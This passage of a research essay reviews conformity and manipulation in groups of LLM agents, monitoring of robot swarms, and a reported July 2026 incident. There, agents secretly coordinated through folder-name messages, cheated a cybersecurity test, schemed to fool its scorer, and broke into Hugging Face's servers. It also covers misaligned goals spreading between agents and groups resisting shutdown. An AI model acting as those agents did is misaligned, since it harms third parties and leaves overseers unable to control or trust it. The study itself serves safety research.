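The figures for lone agents understate the difference between the alerts. Magistrali and Shani averaged them over both orders of listing the two answers, whereas the groups always saw "escalate" first and used a setting that makes choices less random. Under the groups' conditions, Magistrali and Shani's conversion formula gives about 36% and 25% for a lone agent. The group still reversed the ranking of the alerts and more than doubled the gap, so testing one agent would have been a poor guide to the group's behaviour.

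The group's order was arguably the better one, because a complete record is a reason to dismiss. Here, interaction changed a judgement even though no agent had been altered.

### Forecasting an attack from normal behaviour

Magistrali and Shani then tried to predict the effect of altered agents from the normal rounds alone. Their method has three steps:

1. Go through the normal rounds and record how often an agent dismisses when 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the partner choices in its memory were dismissals. Chance gives agents different memories, so the logs cover all six counts.
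2. Work out how often an ordinary agent would meet a dismissal under attack.
3. Find the dismissal rate that reproduces itself under that pressure.

The pressure on an ordinary agent is

φ = ((N − k)m + k) / N

where N is the number of agents, k is the number of altered ones and m is the rate at which ordinary agents dismiss. With 4 altered agents among 12 and m at 0.6537, φ is (8 × 0.6537 + 4) / 12, or about 0.769. Ordinary partners dismiss 65% of the time, but the agent meets a dismissal 77% of the time.

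Nobody knows m in advance, because it depends on φ and φ depends on it. The forecast is the value at which the two agree:

m = Σ C(5, d) φᵈ (1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ g(d), summed from d = 0 to d = 5

Here g(d) is the measured probability of dismissing when d of the five memories are dismissals. The rest of the expression is the probability of having exactly d dismissals in memory, if the memories are independent.

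Magistrali and Shani give g(d) for the alert with the missing record, so it is possible to follow the whole sum for that one. Suppose six of the 12 agents are altered. A slightly refined formula, which stops an agent from being its own partner, makes φ equal to (5m + 6) / 11. If m is 0.478, φ is 0.763:

| Dismissals in memory | Chance of this count | Probability of dismissing, g(d) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
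| 0 | 0.001 | 0.208 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.223 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.266 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.347 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.402 | 0.490 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.258 | 0.661 | 0.171 |

Before rounding, the products add up to 0.478, the value assumed at the start, so 0.478 is the forecast.

With no altered agents, the same calculation gives a dismissal rate of about 0.245. Adding six altered agents first raises the ordinary agents' rate to about 0.41. The ordinary agents' extra dismissals then enter one another's memories, which raises the rate to 0.46, then 0.47, until it levels off near 0.48. In this calculation, the altered agents directly cause about 70% of the rise, and the ordinary agents cause the rest by influencing each other.

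The main test used the other alert, whose record had arrived late. Ordinary agents dismissed it 53 or 54% of the time in normal rounds. Before running the attacks, Magistrali and Shani fixed forecasts for three numbers of altered agents:

| Altered agents (k) | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The average error was 0.6 percentage points. Guessing 65% every time would have given an average error of 2.9 points, so the method adds information, although it only had to cover a narrow range. The researchers had also used earlier attacks with one, three and six altered agents to help choose this type of model.

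Some of that precision was luck. In a later batch with four altered agents, the measured rate was 63.3% instead of 65.8%. Magistrali and Shani found that two errors had partly cancelled out in the main test. The ordinary agents dismissed more often than predicted from their memories, but those memories contained fewer dismissals than the formula assumes. Using the same normal logs, the researchers predicted the rates in attacked groups of up to 48 agents to within 5 percentage points, though the forecasts were consistently too high. With 24 of the 48 agents altered, the forecast was 70.7% and the measured rate 67.4%.

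The method did much worse on the alert with the missing record. After 30 rounds with six altered agents, the ordinary agents dismissed it 60% of the time. The method had forecast 48%, an underestimate, which is the dangerous kind of error for a defender. The normal logs contained very few memories with four or five dismissals of this alert, so the top of the response curve was mostly guesswork. The altered agents may also have been more persuasive than ordinary agents that dismissed the alert just as often.

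Both alerts are borderline, and dismissing them is defensible. Magistrali and Shani also tested an alert that a written rule prohibited agents from dismissing while a required record was missing. Ordinary agents dismissed it 1.1% of the time in normal rounds, and the rate was the same after six altered agents joined and dismissed it without comment. It rose to 4.9% when the altered agents argued for dismissal. The larger shifts therefore apply to cases where the model was already undecided.

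### Letting agents read each other's reasons

An agent's memory normally recorded an ordinary partner's choice but not the reason for it. Adding a one-sentence reason might let sound arguments offset the altered agents' persuasive one. With three altered agents and the missing-record alert, dismissals rose from 26% to 47% when ordinary agents' reasons were hidden, but went from 43% to 41% when they were visible. Visible reasons seemed to offset the attack, but they had already raised dismissals before it began, so the two groups ended only 6 points apart.

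A stricter test with the other alert separated the two effects. Magistrali and Shani copied each group after its normal rounds and continued it both with and without six altered agents. As a further control, they replaced the genuine reasons with random words of the same length. They counted a group as captured if at least five of the six ordinary agents they tracked were dismissing the alert at the end of each of three consecutive rounds.

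| Reasons shown | Dismissals without attack | Dismissals under attack | Captured without attack | Captured under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 69.9% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Genuine | 62.0% | 64.8% | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Genuine reasons made the group less responsive to the attack, but they also moved it closer to capture before the attack began. Random words protected best against capture, presumably because they made the agents less willing to dismiss anything. In another batch, capture took longer with visible reasons than with hidden ones, so it is unclear whether visible reasons delay capture. An operator who looked only at the increase of 2.8 points would have thought this defence had worked.

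### Recovery after the altered agents leave

Each agent remembers only its last five interactions and takes part in about two per round, so the last trace of an altered partner usually disappears from its memory within a few rounds. False scent misleads ants for much longer, until it evaporates. The ordinary agents could still keep the habit going among themselves, depending on how strongly they respond to one another.

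Magistrali and Shani replaced six altered agents with fresh ordinary ones after either five or 30 rounds, using the alert whose record had arrived late:

| Length of attack | Dismissals before | End of attack | After 30 rounds of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 52.9% | 69.6% | 52.9% |
| 30 rounds | 54.3% | 65.8% | 53.1% |

The longer attack had no more lasting effect than the short one. Groups also recovered on average when the researchers intervened only after capture. The researchers replaced the altered agents, turned them into ordinary ones with their memories intact, or removed them, leaving a group of six. All 12 groups, four for each remedy, left the captured state within nine rounds.

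The four groups of six were all captured again between rounds 48 and 56, although no altered agents remained. The other groups did not relapse, but the researchers stopped observing them after 55 or 60 rounds. Groups that had never met an altered agent also fit the definition of capture in one of eight runs in one batch and three of eight in another. A recovered group therefore returns to its normal behaviour, which includes such swings.

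### Groups that stay changed

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found groups that did not recover. They had 50 agents choose between two opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one agent saw the current opinions of all the others and chose again. The agents had no memory and were neither told to agree nor rewarded for agreeing. The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

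The agents tended to follow the majority anyway. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone supports the second option to 1 when everyone supports the first. The probability of choosing the first option was close to

P = ½(1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own leaning. If β is 1 or less, the group has one stable state. If β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough, it has two.

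When β = 2, the group has two stable states only if h is between about −0.27 and 0.27. At h = 0.1, a slight leaning towards the first option, the group can settle with about 99% of its agents on the first option or about 97% on the second. By the researchers' formula, 15 stubborn agents would be enough to push 50 ordinary ones from the first state to the second. The new majority then sustains itself after the stubborn agents leave.

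De Marzo and colleagues saw both outcomes with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Thirty-five stubborn agents switched a group of 50 from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and the group kept the new choice after those agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original choice even after the researchers added and then removed 225 stubborn agents. More than 60% of the opinion pairs had two stable states with this model, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers call a group "misaligned" if it holds the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, whether or not that opinion is wrong or harmful.

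These results are consistent with the recovery in the alert task because both depend on whether a shift in the group's behaviour leads to a larger or smaller further shift. Suppose dismissals among ordinary agents temporarily rise by 10 points. In the fitted model of Magistrali and Shani, this leads to a further rise of about 5 points near the normal level, and of no more than 9 points anywhere, so the disturbance dies out. With β = 2 and opinion evenly split, a shift of 10 points leads to one of nearly 20, and the disturbance grows until almost everyone agrees. A group can have a second stable state only if, somewhere along the curve, a shift leads to a larger one.

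Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the alert task, was one of the weaker conformers in the opinion experiments. With the gender pair, its groups returned to their preferred opinion from every starting point. Larger models generally conformed more, which suggests that groups of them may not recover in the alert task. Even for Llama 3.1 8B the margin is small, because the uncertainty range for the maximum response is about 7.8 to 10.2 points per 10, and a value above 10 would allow a second state.

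Nobody has settled this by running the alert task with a larger model. When Magistrali and Shani screened other models, each gave nearly the same answer to a given alert every time. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, almost never dismissed the two most suspicious alerts and almost always dismissed the other four. If a model's answers never vary in normal rounds, the forecasting method has nothing to measure, though groups of that model might still change their answers under pressure.

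One weakness of the opinion experiments is that the prompt contained only the other agents' opinions, so an agent had little else to go on. Changing the prompt's wording moved some opinion pairs from one stable state to two, or from two to one. Stable states do seem to exist, but the percentages probably depend on the prompt.

### Committed agents at the hubs of a network

In all these experiments, any agent could meet or see any other. Software agents in real use often have fixed contacts, and some have far more than others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 agents on such networks and had them play the naming game with two words.

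The researchers reused tables that Flint, Aiello and colleagues had extracted from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, because querying a live model for every move would have cost too much. Each table lists the probability of each word for every possible memory of five interactions, so for this one game, a language model's local rule is as explicit as a robot's.

Passaro and colleagues let each group settle on one word and then measured the critical fraction of committed agents needed to overturn it, defined as the share at which half the runs flipped. These were the medians across models and word pairs:

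| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Most connected | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with large hubs, 260 well-placed committed agents could achieve what required 1,600 at random positions. The most connected agents on that network had an average of 55 contacts and the least connected had about four, so the most connected took part in nearly 13 times as many interactions. For every model and word pair, placing committed agents at hubs worked at least as well as placing them at random.

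Results varied widely around the medians. In seven cases with committed agents at the least connected positions, the group changed its word only if every member was committed. Some Llama groups gave up a word even without committed agents, as in the original experiments.

Depending on the model, testing a group in which everyone can meet everyone may overstate its resistance to a committed minority. Even when committed agents were placed at random, GPT-4o groups were easier to overturn on sparse networks than in fully mixed groups, with critical fractions of 12% and 17% respectively for the more favoured word. Llama 3.1 70B groups were harder to overturn on sparse networks, where the critical fraction was 31%, compared with 24% in fully mixed groups.

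### Extremist agents and newer models

Chen and colleagues tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They simulated 104 people, each with a persona and about six neighbours, and gave five of them "extremist" instructions: always answer at one end of a seven-point scale, never change position and try to recruit others. In an election scenario, the ordinary agents moved this far towards the extremists' answers:

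| Model | Shift after one round | Final shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.79 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.78 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.82 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.46 | 0.74 |

The Claude agents at first moved almost as far as the other three groups, then largely moved back even though the extremists were still present. Chen and colleagues found no refusals or disclaimers that would explain this. They never removed the extremists, so the experiment does not test whether the other three groups would have recovered without them.

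In a financial-crisis scenario run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one extremist shifted the ordinary agents by 2.79 points and ten shifted them by 2.76. This does not establish a critical fraction of 1%. The simulation used an epidemic model to determine whom the extremists' message reached, in a version where agents who had received the message kept passing it on, so a single source could eventually reach everyone connected to it. The researchers also measured the shift against a survey taken before any interaction, and a group without extremists might also have grown more alarmed just from discussing a crisis.

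The other experiment, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, has a proper baseline without extremists. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The extremists were instructed to defect. With GPT-5.5, cooperation across the whole group was 95.4% without extremists and 83.0% with them.

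If there were five extremists, as in the election scenario, and they defected every time, their own defections would account for between 4 and 5 points of that drop. The ordinary agents' own cooperation rate would then have fallen to about 87%. About 5% of their games were against an extremist, whom they could recognise by its number, so defecting against extremists in self-defence could explain more than half of their decline. The remaining 3 points or so would come from ordinary agents defecting against each other.

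## AI agents that coordinated without being told to

In the experiments with committed minorities, researchers chose the altered agents and decided what they would say. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents formed a group that nobody had planned. OpenAI had launched them separately to take a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

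There are two detailed accounts, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the second with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI could redact what they published.

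### A message board made of folder names

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to break in. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

Each agent worked in its own closed environment, but all installed software from the same internal store. An agent could see traces of the others' installations there and create folders. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible created a folder and used its name to ask for ideas. Other agents found the folder and replied by creating more.

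This is stigmergy, as on an ant trail, but a folder name doesn't evaporate, and it can carry a password or an order.

After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Positive feedback probably helped the board grow, because each answer made it more useful to the next agent that found it. Later growth also came from new agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, many of which found the board. By 13 July, it held more than 70,000 messages and files.

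The agents copied one another's habits. Nearly every message began with "zz", which put it at the top of the list because the usual tool sorted names in reverse alphabetical order. METR suggests the first agent may have picked this up from a folder that happened to be called "zzhacked".

Personal mailboxes took longer to spread. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and asked others to put their replies inside. The first clear case of copying came later, when an agent inspected a third mailbox and made its own within about seven minutes. By 13 July, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

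### From cheating on a test to attacking a company

Within hours, the group had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But the agents had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags immediately.

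The group did correct some other mistakes. When one agent said it had found a pattern in their environments' restart times, others soon disproved it. The belief about the scorer was harder to test, because an agent normally stops running once it submits an answer.

The agents' search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. They got past OpenAI's restrictions and into Hugging Face's systems by combining previously unknown software flaws with login credentials that people had left exposed online. On 11 July, after one agent reported a way in, participation in the attack rose within hours from about 20% to more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

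A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. METR found between three and six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it tried to.

### How the board came back

The July board followed an earlier one. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the software store asking others to upload it. By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes and add their own. Late on 4 July, heavy use by agents brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it on 6 July with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests the next day.

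A new board appeared on 8 July. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about it started a second board, which became the main one. Earlier agents had written their notes in files, but the agents on these boards wrote them in folder names.

The old marks were gone, but the agents still had a shared store and the same kind of impossible task. OpenAI also found that the main model behind the attack had trained while the earlier board was available. In one training run that contributed to this model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training that rewarded models for working together through an official collaboration tool. If so, training had altered the agents' local rule, so clearing the store could not restore it.

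On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. According to OpenAI, however, staff who investigated an alert on 27 June had linked the activity to an improvised message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the board's existence or importance when the store was replaced.

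Anderson also notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring for these tests. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work and did not use the automatic review of risky actions that it offers customers. Its general security monitoring was still running and produced the June alert. OpenAI has since begun monitoring written reasoning, and estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

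### Did the agents imitate one another?

The messages and transcripts establish that hundreds of agents turned to the same target within hours. They are weaker evidence of why. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR used an AI model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

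| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not check these labels closely, but taken at face value, they suggest that most agents joined because the attack looked useful for their own tasks. Hundreds of copies of nearly the same model, all with similar problems, might respond alike to the same discovery even if none was influenced by what the others were doing. Anderson calls such failures correlated. Distinguishing them from imitation would require showing some agents the discovery without showing them how many others had joined.

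The agents on the board were also not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of those that found the board had already been looking for ways to cheat. Only 22% of the tasks had never been solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Anderson points out that agents that were already misbehaving may have been easier to influence, because their peers' example helped justify what they were doing. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages.

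The transcripts have their own weaknesses. METR's investigators could read only a small part of them and left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked results, which agents had produced while testing ways to deceive the scorer. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) treats the record as partial evidence that could be biased in either direction, and says that its reading of the agents as social actors is an interpretation, not a measurement.

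### A swarm or a tribe

Commentators disagreed about how to describe the group's behaviour. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "civilization", and points out that the board looked like people talking partly because language models communicate in English. The essayist Rao describes the opposite view among security sceptics, that this was an ordinary failure of badly isolated software and exposed credentials. Both descriptions could be true, since weak isolation explains how the agents could meet but not what they did next.

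Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents were a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a tribe share norms as well as reacting to their neighbours. In his account, people first imitated their peers, then copied those with prestige and made sacrifices for the group, and finally built institutions that preserved traditions. Morris sees a similar progression in the Hugging Face attack.

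METR's findings support part of this. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Agents also developed rules about who could change shared files. In one case, the agent responsible for a file stopped responding, so a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file only when nobody objected.

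Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. One promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. After another agent pressed it to keep its word, it eventually decided to go ahead, partly for the sake of fairness. But many of these volunteers were nearly out of time or expected the scorer to fail them anyway, so they had less to lose.

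The norms were also unreliable. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. At least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message, but METR found one that apparently trusted a signature without checking it. Morris says the agents introduced signatures because of impersonators, and the case METR describes began when one agent accidentally impersonated another.

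Local imitation alone does not explain the assignments or the rules about files, and a board that every member can read is not really local. It is less clear that the agents developed their own culture in four days. Their models had learned from human writing and had been trained to work in teams, so the agents may have reproduced habits they already had.

Removing a few members should do little to stop a swarm, but removing the coordinators should weaken a group that depends on them. Early on 12 July, all 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators stopped running, for unknown reasons. Activity fell sharply, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, so the fall is not good evidence that the coordinators were essential. By the next day, another agent was coordinating those that remained, and the group had gained administrator access to the software store.

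*When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that researchers should pay attention when models call themselves a swarm, because people associate the word with destructive behaviour as well as collective intelligence, and a model's idea of what it is can affect what it does.

### Experiments on how behaviour spreads

In an experiment, researchers can remove messages between agents and see what changes, which nobody could do during the attack. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents exchanged reports before deploying software and were required to keep audit logging on. They broke this rule in 503 of 2,400 decisions. The researchers then removed the messages their method had identified as responsible and asked the agents to decide again. In the cases they retested, the violation rate fell from 98% to 9%.

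Removing the same number of messages, chosen by the strength of their individual effects, left the rate at 49%. In most cases the influence was redundant, so another message could presumably replace a removed one. The experiment shows that messages from peers can cause violations, but the task matters too. In a second task, agents had to wait for an identity check before approving requests, and they never broke the rule in 1,800 decisions.

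*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. Six agents shared a coding project. One was instructed to promote an ideology and could act only by sending direct messages. The researchers had another model rewrite these instructions over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the ideology.

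A devotion to whales spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and agents that had not started with it began to write to others about it. A belief in the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest. Agents with no task were more susceptible, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely.

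Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Their defence, a warning about ideas that spread themselves, might work less well on a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The ideologies had nothing to do with the agents' coding work, whereas the message board offered help with the task an agent was stuck on, and the agent might still accept that help despite the warning.

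Other defences have been less effective. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent would write misaligned goals into a memory that later agents inherit. Every leading model in the study could do so, and the goals survived 100 unrelated sessions. An AI auditor reduced the rate at which they spread from 71% to 34%. With the memory removed, the rate was still 11%, because some agents passed the goals on through ordinary files. OpenAI's agents had likewise found a new way to leave messages after losing their first board.

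*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that it is also easier to keep a belief out of a population than to remove it once it has taken hold. This fits the opinion experiments in which groups stayed changed after the stubborn agents left. Giving agents a suitable belief beforehand could make them reject the new one entirely, much as the warning did.

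### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Companies usually test one agent at a time. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that such tests cannot guarantee the safety of a group, using a deliberately simple example with three capabilities:

1. One agent has capability A, such as knowing a password.
2. Another agent has capability B, such as being able to reach the login page.
3. Anyone who has both A and B can reach C, the forbidden capability of entering the system.

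Neither agent can reach C alone, so both pass their tests, but together they can reach it. This can happen only if some capability requires more than one other. If each capability required only one other, any route to C would start from a single capability. One of the agents would already have that capability and could reach C without help, so its own test would have revealed the danger.

The proof rules out a guarantee that safe agents will form a safe group, but it does not show how often they form unsafe ones. The Hugging Face group is only a partial example, because its agents were already trying to cheat. An agent could not learn how its answer was scored, because it stopped running when it submitted. With the board, it could leave behind a script that reported on the scoring to the others. One such script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, which no agent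 working alone could have learned this way.

People can exploit the same gap on purpose. Anderson describes an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude. The hackers had Claude divide the operation into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to other Claude agents.

Willingness to accept human control may not carry over from single agents to groups either. An earlier result showed that an agent unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show that agents that would each accept being switched off when alone can resist it as a group, once each takes the others' choices into account.

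Researchers had warned of such problems before July 2026. Anderson cites a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues on dangerous capabilities or goals that a group has but none of its members has alone. By August 2025, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* had argued that harmful values could spread between AI systems well after their release, so ensuring a model was aligned at the end of training would not necessarily prevent the spread.

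Anderson goes further and expects rogue groups to become more ambitious than the agents that form them. An agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit help, and groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. The Hugging Face case gives this mixed support, because the agents sought help when they were stuck, but the group never pursued a goal beyond passing its test.

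Coordination doesn't always make agents much more capable. Anderson reports an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents with the same amount of computation. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where agents can try many routes before defenders respond and can combine discoveries that are of little use on their own.

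## Ways to monitor collective behaviour

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began to monitor its agents' written reasoning. This method examines one agent at a time, but in many swarms that went wrong, most members were following their usual rules. The cockroaches under the lighter shelter and the ants circling their nest were doing so. An operator can also watch the state of the whole group, members' influence on one another, or the results of their work.

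### Robots that judge their neighbours

Most research on monitoring swarms is about finding faulty robots. A robot whose computer has died cannot report its own failure, so its neighbours have to notice. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, designed a method that needs no advance description of normal behaviour. The robots treat whatever most of them are doing as normal, and they repeat these steps every ten seconds:

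1. Each robot observes the others within a metre and answers six yes-or-no questions about each one. Has it mostly had a neighbour within 15 centimetres? Has it mostly had one between 15 and 30 centimetres away? Has it covered a reasonable distance? Does it turn while moving? Does it turn when others are near? Does it turn when nobody is near?
2. The robots exchange their answers and keep the majority answer to each question.
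3. Each robot counts how many of its neighbours show each of the 64 possible patterns of answers, and classes common patterns as normal and rare ones as abnormal.
4. It repeats this classification ten times a second for nine seconds, then votes against any neighbour that it classed as abnormal most of the time.
5. In the tenth second, the robots exchange votes. A robot that has received more than five votes about a neighbour adopts the majority verdict and passes it on.

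The classification in step 3 imitates the immune system, in which some cells attack and others restrain them. In the model, a pattern is tolerated only if many robots share it, because a rare pattern does not sustain enough restraining cells.

Tarapore and colleagues simulated ten-minute runs of 20 e-puck robots, one of them faulty. In tasks where all robots did the same thing, such as flocking or gathering, the swarm flagged a robot with failed motors or badly disturbed obstacle sensors 89% of the time on average. It flagged a robot whose obstacle sensors detected nothing 55% of the time, and one that misjudged its neighbours' positions 32% of the time. When the robots were foraging, this last figure fell to 1%.

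The method detects unusual behaviour, and many of the faults it missed had little visible effect. Foraging robots hardly used the sensor that misjudged positions, so the fault rarely changed what they did. When a robot in a flock could not detect obstacles, the others moved out of its way, which prevented collisions but also hid the fault.

When no robot was faulty, the swarm classed each one as normal 97 to 99% of the time. At 98%, a swarm of 1,000 healthy robots would have about 20 under suspicion at any moment, and if one more robot were faulty, the operator would have to find it among them. Some of the false alarms were reasonable because the robots were behaving unusually, even though they had no fault. In two flocking runs, the suspects included robots that took between 40 seconds and two minutes to find the flock.

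Detection took 51 seconds on average, or 127 seconds when the robots' clocks were not synchronised. *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) reports a later test of the approach on seven real robots in three tasks, in which the robots reliably detected hardware faults in one another.

These tests used broken robots, not robots altered to send false data. Three of the six answers depend partly on data that the observed robot sends about its own turning, and an attacker could presumably make the robot send false data.

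### When the whole group changes together

Tarapore and colleagues also had all 20 healthy robots switch tasks, for example from flocking to gathering around a landmark and back. The false-alarm rate stayed at or below 1%, whether the robots switched together or one by one. This tolerance is useful when the operator has ordered the switch. But if a bad software update altered all 20 robots in the same way, each would still resemble its neighbours, so there would be no alarm.

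Comparing swarm members with their neighbours becomes less reliable even before a change has reached all of them. Lau, Bate and Timmis, in *Immune-Inspired Error Detection for Multiple Faulty Robots in Swarm Robotics*, simulated ten foraging robots that compared themselves with others within 2 metres. Every 250 seconds, each robot checked whether the number of items it had collected, the energy it had used or the distance it had travelled was unusual compared with the others. The method detected every error when one robot was faulty, but 55% when eight were. Healthy robots also increasingly classed themselves as faulty, and Lau and colleagues reported that these false alarms rose by about 10 percentage points for each additional faulty robot.

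O’Keeffe (2025), in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*, studied gradual wear, which can affect every robot at once. Each robot records five-second samples of its speed, turning and power use. Every 50 seconds, it compares each sample with its own recent behaviour and with that of the others. For motors in a swarm of ten, the rule is:

Change in a sample's score = A(1 + 0.24K) − 0.3B − 1.2

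A measures how well the sample matches the robot's own recent behaviour, and B is the sum of its matches with the other nine robots. K is its best match with a stored example of a known fault, or zero if there is none. A score above 1 raises an alarm. These values are invented to show how the rule works:

| Situation | A | B | K | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worn robot | 3 | 1.8 | 0 | +1.26 |
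| Most robots worn | 3 | 8.1 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Most robots worn, known fault | 3 | 8.1 | 1.25 | +0.27 |

A single worn robot triggers an alarm in the first round. When most of the other robots are worn too, the same behaviour lowers the score, so there is no alarm. A stored example of the fault makes the score rise again and pass 1 after four rounds, or 200 seconds.

In O'Keeffe's simulations, false alarms became more common once six or more of the ten robots were wearing out. The worn robots made one another look normal, and the few healthy ones stood out. Stored examples improved detection, but false alarms still increased when most of the swarm was worn. Stored examples also help only with faults the swarm has encountered before.

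### Comparing a robot with a prediction

Instead of relying on the majority, a monitor can predict what a healthy robot would do. Millard, Timmis and Winfield did this in *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots* for a single e-puck robot driving around a walled arena 80 centimetres wide. They gave a simulator the robot's program and current position, let the robot and the simulation run for a few seconds, and measured the distance between the real and predicted positions. Then they restarted the simulation from the robot's new position.

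Millard and colleagues tested a robot with a slightly slow left wheel, which makes it veer gently to one side. After five seconds, the faulty robot had often not strayed far enough to stand out. After 15 seconds, the simulation had also diverged from the healthy robot, mainly because it modelled the wall sensors crudely. An interval of ten seconds gave almost perfect results. Averaging successive measurements removed brief errors near the wall but also delayed the alarm. They warn that another fault might need a different interval.

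In principle, this method would still work if every robot developed the same slow wheel. It could also reveal a tampered program, because the simulator would be running the original. It would not reveal a harmful rule in the original, since the real and simulated robots would both follow it. Millard and colleagues tested only one robot, which they tracked with motion-capture cameras. Predicting a robot in a swarm is harder, because small errors about its neighbours change what the simulated robot does next.

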